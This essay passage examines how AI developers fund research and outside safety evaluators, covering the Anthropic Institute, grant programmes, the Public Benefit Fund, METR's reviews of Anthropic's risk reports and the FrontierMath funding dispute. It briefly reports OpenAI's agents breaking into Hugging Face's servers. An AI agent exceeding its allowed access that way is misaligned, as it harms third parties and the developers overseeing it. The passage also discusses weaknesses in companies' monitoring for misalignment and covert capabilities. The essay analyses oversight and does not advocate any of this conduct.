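*Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (Ekpotu, 2026) reports that Botvinick, Korinek and Hitzig joined the Anthropic Institute, which the company launched on 11 March 2026. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute, which combines three existing teams that test the limits of Claude's abilities, study how people use Claude, and track its effects on jobs.

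Anthropic said at the launch that the institute would have information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and would report candidly on what it learned. The company put its policy staff, who promote its positions to governments, in a separate department, which is sensible given what happened to OpenAI's economists.

In May Anthropic (2026) published the institute's research agenda, promising more detailed and frequent data on how people use Claude at work, research on where society most needs protection against new threats, and more information on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work. The last would be especially useful, because outsiders have no other way to measure that speedup.

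The agenda includes some awkward questions. One is whether AI companies could deliberately slow the spread of AI through particular industries. Another is who should have the power to slow AI research if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly. A third is how outsiders could study the real-world use of AI without depending on the companies. But the agenda leaves out the question of whether Anthropic should be training more powerful models at all. Similarly, scholars funded with genome ethics money could not study whether the genome project was worth its cost.

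Anthropic wrote in May that "we want to share as much of that information as we can", but the company decides how much to share. Neither announcement gives researchers a right to publish over management's objection, sets aside a fixed budget or commits the institute to releasing results that would hurt sales. Anthropic drew up the agenda with some outside influence from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Cuéllar, who was a trustee at the time, joined management three months later.

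The institute may still publish a lot that nobody else could. Registering its studies publicly when they begin would be a good test, because readers could then count how many are never published.

### Is an insider worth more than an outside critic?

Researchers employed by AI developers can change company practices in ways that outside critics would struggle to match. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a short document that describes what an AI system is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Developers now routinely publish model cards. Anthropic says its institute will also shape the company's decisions. For example, it says the institute's analyses of cyber threats feed into Project Glasswing, the company's effort to help defenders secure their software.

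When a scholar joins a company, though, the public loses someone who could comment freely and whom a court or legislature could treat as neutral. The loss is larger because, as Brundage's point about hype implies, listeners discount even an insider's honest warnings. Recruitment may also be a form of industrial selection. A company that hires people who already think it should build AI carefully doesn't need to change their minds, and people who think nobody should build AI will seldom apply.

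Employment doesn't silence everyone, however. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

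Two dozen people were still willing to talk six weeks after OpenAI fired the three researchers. They spoke anonymously, so readers can't check what they know or tell how many of their colleagues agree. They could be a large part of the safety staff or a small, unhappy minority at two companies that employ thousands.

Some employees say alarming things under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but he was quoting an essay by his chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. AI companies evidently let staff say that AI is dangerous. Employees seem to take a much greater risk when they describe a specific failure at their own company, which is the information a regulator would need.

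In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some people in the industry nevertheless want the most powerful models to stay inside the companies and outsiders to use only products built on them. Almost no one but employees could then examine those models, and the public would depend even more on employees to report what they found.

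## Grants from AI developers to outside researchers

AI developers also fund scholars they don't employ. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million in grants for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. University labs, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI's Superalignment team suggested the topics, such as how people could use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The grants were for research on how to control AI smarter than people, on the assumption that someone would build it.

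Later programmes are larger and cover much more than alignment. In 2025 OpenAI started NextGenAI, which according to SiliconANGLE (2025) provides 15 research institutions with $50 million in funding, computing power and credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models). In 2026 Anthropic promised $200 million for economic research alone.

### From $50,000 awards to $5 million experiments

Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, announced in June 2025, funded research on how AI affects jobs and productivity (Anthropic, 2025). Awards ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic asked winners to present their findings within six months. PhD students could apply.

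On 10 June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million to a new Economic Futures Research Fund. It announced the pledge alongside its policy proposals and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that governments should promise support to people whom AI harms financially, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). Few details were available that day.

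Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (July 2026) sets out plans to spend mainly on projects of $5 million to $30 million. The company will not directly fund anything below $1 million, which is 20 times the earlier maximum grant of $50,000. If projects stay within the planned range, the $200 million fund will pay for between seven and 40 of them. The same money would have paid for 4,000 grants at the earlier maximum.

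Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It thought large projects would achieve more, and it had found many small grants hard to manage.

The first reason is a good one for some questions. A $50,000 grant couldn't show, for example, what happens when people receive $1,500 a month for three years, whether or not they work. Paying 500 people would cost $27 million before anyone hired a researcher. Even at that size, with 1,000 other people for comparison and about 60% of everyone normally in work, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in employment only if it was about 7.5 percentage points or more.

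The second reason is weaker, because Anthropic could have paid someone else to manage the small grants. It says it is interested in partners who could run a programme of small pilots. If those partners chose the projects themselves, this would be arm's-length funding, in which an interested party gives the money but a body it doesn't control awards it.

Large grants also limit who can apply. Universities, research institutes and policy research organisations can apply, and so can non-profits that have already run large field experiments. Individuals can't apply in their own name. A trade union with no record of running experiments would have to find a university or institute to apply, even though the company wants to test workplace designs that workers helped create.

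A $10 million grant can pay for a large part of a research centre's staff, so the centre's director has more reason to think about renewal than a professor with $50,000 for a research assistant.

### Which questions the money is for

Anthropic chose five priorities:

- how employers bring AI into workplaces, and who gains from it
- retraining, job placement and education
- income support for people who lose work to AI, perhaps for good
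- ways to give workers a stake in AI's profits before disruption arrives, such as investment accounts or dividends
- public spending on jobs and services, including guaranteed jobs for displaced workers

These priorities overlap heavily with the Economic Policy Framework, a set of proposals Anthropic published in June. The company says it will fund research on the framework's proposals as well as on other open questions. It cites the framework when explaining the last two priorities, both in the agenda and on the fund's page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*. So a company trying to influence economic policy will pay universities to test policies it has already proposed. That is better than promoting them untested, but the company still decides which policies receive a $20 million trial.

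Anthropic invites some research that could cost it money, including studies comparing taxes on corporate profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, as well as pilots in which firms that use AI pay local residents a continuing return. It would probably have left these topics out if it wanted only flattering research.

But nearly all of the agenda is about adjusting to AI. It doesn't include whether developers should release models more slowly, whether a few of them have too much market power, or how Anthropic's own product and pricing decisions affect employment. Governments would pay for most of the remedies it lists. Anthropic's interest in tax credits for employers who keep their workers is the closest it comes to slowing anything down.

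The 2025 programme had a broader list of research questions. They included which sectors were losing jobs overall and how fast new jobs were replacing old ones, so an economist could use an award just to measure job losses. The list also included how to speed up the adoption of AI and which regulatory reforms would "unleash AI's potential for economic growth", questions that suited the company's interests. The new agenda drops that language and concentrates on interventions.

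Anthropic says it welcomes ambitious proposals on questions outside its priorities, though it is more likely to fund those within them. The list of funded projects will show how many of the outside proposals it supports.

The risk of biased results is probably lower here than in drug research. Anthropic's sales hardly depend on whether wage insurance or a retraining scheme works, so it has little reason to prefer one answer. It has a much stronger interest in which questions people ask, because if policymakers and the public are comparing retraining schemes, they may spend less time discussing whether to restrict Anthropic's product.

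### Who picks the projects and who may publish

Anthropic's agenda does not name the people who will choose the projects. It also does not specify whether grantees need the company's approval to publish, or whether Anthropic may read a paper before publication. A university considering a grant needs written answers to both publication questions, since Facebook and the Technical University of Munich also described their arrangement in reassuring general terms.

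The agenda does contain one helpful condition. Anthropic wants partners who will publicly share what they are learning at key milestones, because it thinks normal publication is too slow for AI. A funder would find it hard to suppress a trial if its early results were already public.

Checking for an effect repeatedly during a trial makes a false positive more likely. If a programme has no effect and researchers test for one five times during the trial, each time at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Medical researchers deal with this by setting stricter thresholds for the early tests before the trial starts, and grantees could do the same.

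The company is also especially interested in pilots that it could scale up dramatically "if they show promise". This is sensible policy, but it gives researchers a reason to find promising results, because only a successful pilot continues and grows. Preregistration would help, as would guaranteeing that a team whose programme fails can still apply for the next grant on equal terms.

### Studying distressed users and teenagers

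Economists study a harm that would take years to develop and would affect the whole economy. Research on chatbots and mental health is more awkward for the companies because a finding could lead directly to a lawsuit or a change in the product.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* offered up to $2 million in grants of $5,000 to $100,000 each. By late January the company had received more than 1,000 entries, and its own "team of experts" had reviewed them. The programme came from OpenAI's safety systems organisation, so the people responsible for the product's safety were close to the decision about who would study that safety. OpenAI's for-profit company, not its non-profit foundation, funded and administered the programme.

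If the average grant was $50,000, OpenAI could fund 40 projects and had to reject at least 96% of the applications. A funder with that many applicants could easily practise industrial selection by choosing honest researchers whose methods seldom find harm. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so, but outsiders could check only by comparing the winning proposals with the rejected ones, which applicants usually expect a funder to keep private.

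OpenAI has also offered $5 million for research on teenagers. The call for proposals reportedly opened just after the company launched a product for teens, so any findings will come too late to affect the launch. OpenAI reportedly scores applicants on their independence, which is a good idea that other funders could copy. But this covers only the researcher's side of the relationship, and even a very independent researcher needs data and a right to publish.

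Anthropic has its own $5 million programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing. It offers money, model access and technical support to researchers who build evaluations, which are standard tests that developers can run on a model. The company promises that grantees "will work fully independently" and will publish their work as open-source projects. Vota (2026) advertised the grants to researchers that September, in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, as funding for tests of whether a model answers a distressed user safely.

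It is safer for an AI developer to fund an open test than a finding. Anyone can run the test on Claude or a competitor's model, and Anthropic couldn't quietly withdraw it. If the test is too easy, another researcher can show this and write a harder one.

Testing a chatbot's answers may show that it responds badly to someone who mentions suicide, but not whether people who confide in a chatbot every night for a year end up lonelier. To find that out, researchers need to follow real users over time, preferably with records of their conversations, which the company holds.

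### Five percent of the shares

Anthropic's largest promise could eventually pay for far more research than all of these programmes, or for none. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It mentioned large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups as possible uses, and suggested that the fund might take bolder action on job losses than the $200 million allows.

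Anthropic had contributed the 846,840,960 shares by 26 October, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. Investors paid $83 a share when Anthropic went public in November, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). At that price, the fund's shares would be worth about $70 billion, or 350 times the economic research fund.

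The figure of 5% invites comparison with the genome project's ethics budget, but the two have little else in common:

| | Genome ethics budget | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of what | The genome institute's grant spending, every year | The company's shares, contributed once, with possible additions |
| What it pays for | Research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genomics | Many kinds of giving, but no lobbying or political donations |
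| Who decides | Outside reviewers score proposals and the institute makes the awards | Anthropic's board, until it approves another arrangement |
| What guarantees it | An act of Congress | The company's own commitment |

In its announcement, Anthropic did not set aside any of the money for research on the company's effects on society. The board could spend all of it on medicine or cash payments without breaking any promise it has made, and this might do more good than funding many more papers on AI ethics.

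The money also hasn't left the company. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and Token Runner notes that the shares do not count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. They become a gift only when the board gives them away or sells them and donates the proceeds. The board also has discretion to add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half and stays there for most of six months. From a starting price of $83, the price would first have to pass $124.50.

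Anthropic's board has some independence from ordinary shareholders. Zinner reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, while the founders' special share controls the vote for the other three. This arrangement offers more protection than most corporate foundations have against investors who want the money back, but it offers much less to a critic who wants a grant, because the same directors oversee the business.

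The endowment is held in Anthropic's own shares, so a study that knocked 1% off the share price would cost the fund about $700 million, more than three times the economic research budget. Any organisation that depended on the fund would have reason to hope the price stayed high. ELSI scholars had a milder version of this incentive, because an unwelcome paper could hardly have changed the genome budget overnight. Anthropic could remove most of the problem by selling the shares gradually and giving the proceeds to a foundation with an outside board.

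Anthropic may still do something similar. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive support. Anthropic has promised to publish the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. It also counts the fund towards a total of roughly 20% of its shares for the public good. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) explains that most of this total comes from pledges by founders and staff and a company scheme that matches staff pledges.

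### Free credits, subscriptions and data

Companies can also support researchers with free or discounted products. Anthropic has given scientists free credits through its AI for Science programme since May 2025, at first mainly in biology. In August 2026, it opened the programme to other fields and added 10,000 one-year subscriptions, free at the standard level and $15 a month for heavier use (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). By October the company had supported hundreds of projects, and its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners.

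Most of this supports ordinary science, not research on AI's harms, but credits are still funding. The smallest of the 2025 economic awards gave a researcher $10,000 in cash and $5,000 in credits, so a third of the support could be spent only on Claude. Credits probably cost the company less than their face value, because it runs Claude on computers it already operates.

Free access to models influences research differently from cash. A scientist can spend cash on any company's model or on a graduate student, but a lab that builds a year's work around free use of Claude will find it hard to switch when the year ends. If the lab studies AI itself, free access to one company's models may also determine which company's faults it finds. That could work against the company providing the access, since researchers would examine Claude closely and leave a less open competitor's models alone.

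A company that supplies research tools can also compete with the researchers who use them. Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, describes how an OpenAI researcher offered help and credit to an outside mathematician after the company had used enormous computing power to solve the problem he was working on. Farrell, a political scientist, calls this relationship predatory. OpenAI denies having seen the mathematician's unpublished work. Whoever is right, a scholar who depends on a company for tools will find it hard to challenge that company over credit.

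Data may be more useful than cash or credits to people studying AI's effects. Anthropic offered its 2025 award winners advice on analysing its Economic Index, a collection of data on how people use Claude at work. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page links to another dataset, Anthropic Insights, which the company posted to help independent researchers study how people use Claude.

When a company posts a dataset, it doesn't have to approve each project, so it can't choose which researchers get access. But it still decides what the dataset includes, and outsiders can't compare the dataset with the full records, just as academics couldn't check Facebook's faulty dataset. An auditor with access to the full records could check a sample and publish the result without seeing any researcher's findings.

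### Pooling the money

To give its grants more authority, a company can put the money in a pool and let others choose the researchers. AI developers have done this in two quite different ways.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. The four companies and several philanthropists paid for it. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but when Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over.

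Pooling protects a grantee from the whims of one company, but gives much less protection when the research embarrasses every company in the pool. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a rival funder's appeal for donations, argues that developers prefer safety solutions that improve their own financial position. Four developers in a pool would share that preference, and none would welcome a study supporting strict limits on large models.

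The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, runs the other pool, the Alignment Project. The project launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Grants can reach £1 million. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI was providing £5.6 million, or about 21%. The companies' combined share is higher, since Anthropic and Amazon also contribute.

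The institute runs the selection, and OpenAI said its money would not change the process. If OpenAI left, the project would lose about a fifth of its budget. This arrangement is close to the common pool that De Vries and Bosk proposed for bioethics.

The Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems safe and controllable, which nearly every contributor wants, so its handling of research that donors dislike is untested. The institute also depends on the companies for access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. But the companies do not award the grants themselves, which removes their most direct form of influence, and developers have been willing to pay on these terms. Anthropic could have put some of its $200 million into a similar pool for economics.

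### O'Connor's warning and the shortage of public money

In September 2026, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor asked in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* what harm Anthropic's $200 million would do to the "funding-starved social sciences". O'Connor co-wrote the work on industrial distraction described earlier. She and another philosopher, Craig Callender, set out her general argument in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*.

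O'Connor and Callender warn that industries often influence research through methods that fit academic norms, such as industrial distraction, so the scholars involved may not notice their part in it.

On this argument, the fund could do harm even if every study Anthropic pays for were excellent. Twenty good trials of retraining and income support would make job losses look like something for workers and governments to adapt to. The agenda also includes taxes on AI and public ownership stakes, which put some of the burden on the industry. That partly answers the argument, but not the complaint that nobody gets $20 million to study whether to slow AI down.

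Researchers can defend taking AI developers' money by pointing out that public money is scarce, which O'Connor concedes with the phrase "funding-starved." Farrell writes that the Trump administration is eliminating National Science Foundation support for political science, economics and sociology just as OpenAI and Anthropic promise enormous sums. An economist who turns Anthropic down may have no other way to test a guaranteed-jobs scheme. If AI then puts millions of people out of work, governments will have to choose a policy without that evidence. This defense is strong for large experiments but weak for a philosopher who mainly needs time.

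Scarcity of funding also makes O'Connor's worry more serious. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulations, a company has the most influence when nobody else is paying. Likewise, the fewer other funders there are, the more Anthropic's choice of questions determines what the field studies. So scarcity may justify an individual scholar in taking the grant, but it isn't evidence that the field will be healthy if everyone does.

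Farrell's own answer is to restore social science that starts from the public interest and doesn't depend on AI companies, as he argued with Alison Gopnik and James Evans in the *New York Times*. They write that the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Anthropic's agenda fits that description well. Farrell also suspects that some executives fund social science because AI is unpopular and they want to make it more acceptable, but he gives no evidence of anyone's motives.

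Others doubt that industry money distorts much, at least in philosophy. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* responds to an open letter in which O'Connor and Callender asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties. The essay accepts disclosure, but argues that most philosophical work on AI is already hostile to the technology because journals and grant committees reward people who find problems. On this view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the literature less lopsided. The essay also contends that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and favours work on social justice, influences scholars far more than Google does.

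The point about Mellon is fair, and a good disclosure rule would also cover foundations. (The essay itself discloses support from the John Templeton Foundation.) But the number of critical papers can't show whether companies influence the field. A company may be happy to fund criticism of biased software, which it can fix, if this leaves fewer people studying whether it should sell the software at all. Economics also differs from philosophy because reviewers can't check a field experiment just by reading the argument.

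It is hard to define which benefits researchers should disclose. The philosopher Patrick Lin, commenting on O'Connor and Callender's post, asked whether a paid trip to an AI conference would count. Free credits raise the same difficulty, because a scholar who would disclose a $50,000 grant might not think to mention a free subscription.

Another commenter, Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but worried that journals might next start refusing to review industry-funded papers. Callender replied that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though universities could go further without banning anything. The University of California lets its researchers take tobacco money but requires a special review. A similar review of large grants from AI developers could establish, before anyone signs, who chose the project and whether the company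 can block a paper's publication.

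## Outside safety evaluators and the donors behind them

Some of the people who check AI developers' safety claims refuse the developers' grants and fees. The best known of them are at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. OpenAI brought METR in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. It needs the developers' help for much of this work, because only they can give it access to unreleased models or to records of how their staff use them.

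### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models). This rule seems to have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Barnes, appears to allow such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

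In August 2026, METR's *Updates* page reported funding commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. METR has about 35 employees, so this is roughly $2 million per employee.

METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues flatly that it is not, partly because of the tokens. Tokens are the main product these companies sell, so an evaluator that turns down cash but takes millions of dollars' worth of tokens still has something to lose.

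METR could ask its donors to pay for tokens. Epoch AI, another non-profit that studies AI, got $600,000 from a foundation in July 2026 for its computing budget. But donors can't buy METR access to unreleased models or to companies' internal monitoring records, because the companies don't sell either.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets, because no company would give access to one that leaked. In February, METR (2026) described its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. The policy covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as technical secrets, so outsiders who want to judge METR's independence rely partly on what METR chooses to tell them.

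### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) arguing, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. The argument had eight main claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others were that training was very unlikely to have produced severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had. (Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, which nobody would call an outside check.)

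METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which included material left out of the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on that document alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto all of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all of its conclusions.

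The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, a reason that weakens as the models improve, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

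Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this but could not show them the examples. A reader with only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and would have had no way to find out.

METR could criticise Anthropic quite sharply even while Anthropic held a veto. Still, this was "independence by permission", as Wagner said of Meta's election study. An unused veto is also weak evidence that a company tolerates criticism, because readers see only the reviews that are published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had a similar gap. Companies could withdraw silently, so readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then left.

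Better evidence comes from what happened after METR was harsh on developers. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. METR's president also testified to the US Senate about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and three weeks later METR published the results of a test in which one of its employees had helped find new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. I expect the real trouble to start when an evaluator finds, a week before a company plans to sell a model, that the model is too dangerous to release. No published review has yet reported such a finding.

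### Closer access and redacted evidence

On 15 October Anthropic announced a new arrangement that gave a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as the company's own risk team. They also got company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

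Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Meta's outside academics could have benefited from the same safeguard.

On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell how far this reflected worry about a race to build dangerous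 AI and how far it reflected a wish to protect the company's lead.

One disclosure that survived redaction concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that figure the public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the speed-up was to 2. METR could point this out only because it had read both versions.

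In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that private checking is enough. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Accountants can check a company's books in private because other accountants broadly agree on how to do it. With AI risk, other researchers need to see the evidence to judge the evaluator's method.

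### FrontierMath and the secret funder

Epoch AI took money from OpenAI to create FrontierMath, a test that would be used on OpenAI's own models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its very hard, unpublished problems. Keeping the problems secret was supposed to stop AI companies from training models on the answers. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%.

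OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had apparently told Epoch to keep the funding quiet until 20 December, the day it unveiled o3. The contributors learned even later. A contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that nobody had told them about the funding that day, and that most had assumed only Epoch would use the problems. According to The Decoder, the contributors' own confidentiality agreements covered only the problems.

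Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that such tests are expensive and that Epoch approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. It can see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch holds back to test models independently. OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

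Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the held-back questions. That test would expose a company that had trained on the answers wholesale, but it could easily miss a smaller advantage. If a model solves 25% of the 250 questions its developer can see, its score on the 50 held-back questions could differ by about 13 percentage points through luck alone.

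The secrecy did more damage than the money. If Epoch had announced in November that OpenAI had paid for the test and could read most of it, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have treated the December score with more caution. Epoch later published who owned and could see the questions, and it promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and data access from the start. It should probably also refuse any contract that forbids it to name its funder, since signing one would largely defeat its promise of openness.

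### Donors who own part of the companies

Epoch AI now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists about $15.5 million from the same foundation in 2025 on its *Financial Transparency* page. MATS also accepted OpenAI subscriptions worth an estimated $120,000.

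Gyges points out that Coefficient's main funders are also investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

METR's connection to Coefficient is weaker. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Gyges also believes that $10 million from the foundation reached METR through RAND, a research organisation, but admits to having no proof that anyone planned this. According to the grant description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, the money supported RAND's work on a project called Canary. The description doesn't mention METR, though METR had announced its own funding for Canary in 2024. So the foundation supported RAND's share of a project that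 RAND and METR had in common, but the claim that the money reached METR is an inference.

METR's own donor list contains more direct ties. It includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as another investor. They may have sold their shares since. METR's ban on gifts from company employees doesn't mention investors or former employees who kept their shares. That gap matters more now that Anthropic has gone public and its shareholders can sell shares to pay for donations.

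None of this shows that a donor softened a finding, and METR's reviews don't read as though anyone had. Industrial selection is a more plausible worry. Donors who invested in Anthropic presumably thought a careful company could build powerful AI safely, and they may prefer to fund researchers who agree.

METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Tom Cunningham, who quit OpenAI's economic research team, now works at METR. Former insiders know where to look for problems, but they may also have friends at their old company or grudges against it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That would be cheap for an organisation with $71 million in commitments, and METR should do it.

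Another objection, probably the strongest, is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges treats this objection as the least important. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

### The UN panel's unwritten rules

Scientists who advise governments face similar questions, even when they don't test models. The UN General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence about AI for its member states. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. When reporters asked about ties to companies, a UN official replied that the panel would exchange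 information with private research labs under the conflict-of-interest safeguards its founding resolution requires, according to Citizen Portal.

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the resolution did not set out how the panel would decide its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate panel, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. In July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the AI panel's preliminary report still did not make clear how its independence was "understood, secured and demonstrated".

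These criticisms concern one nominee and missing procedures, and are not evidence that a company influenced the preliminary report. But without clear public rules, the panel will find it hard to answer anyone who suspects company influence.

### Who counts as independent

Several groups have tried to define an independent evaluator. Anthropic said in October that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the condition on shares, but the condition on dependence is harder to meet because its team works on Anthropic's hardware and needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator the consulting firm Accenture, which has a business partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt Claude.

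Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, founded the institute AVERI to develop standards for AI audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a paper he wrote with colleagues at 27 other institutions. The paper proposes eight principles, including independence, access to information and continuous monitoring. It also proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Companies are not required to follow these recommendations.

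Evaluators and developers have also written rules for themselves. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy, which is modelled on larger, well-established industries. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, says outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence", but recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to the companies' judgement.

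An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. The fund would help evaluators that now have to charge the companies they examine. It would do less for METR, which already has donors and needs a right of access that a company can't withdraw after a bad review.

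## What studies of funding, disclosure and research topics have measured

To learn whether money generally affects what researchers conclude, someone has to compare many studies by who paid for them. One organisation's donor list, such as the one METR publishes, can't show this, though critics can argue about what those donors want.

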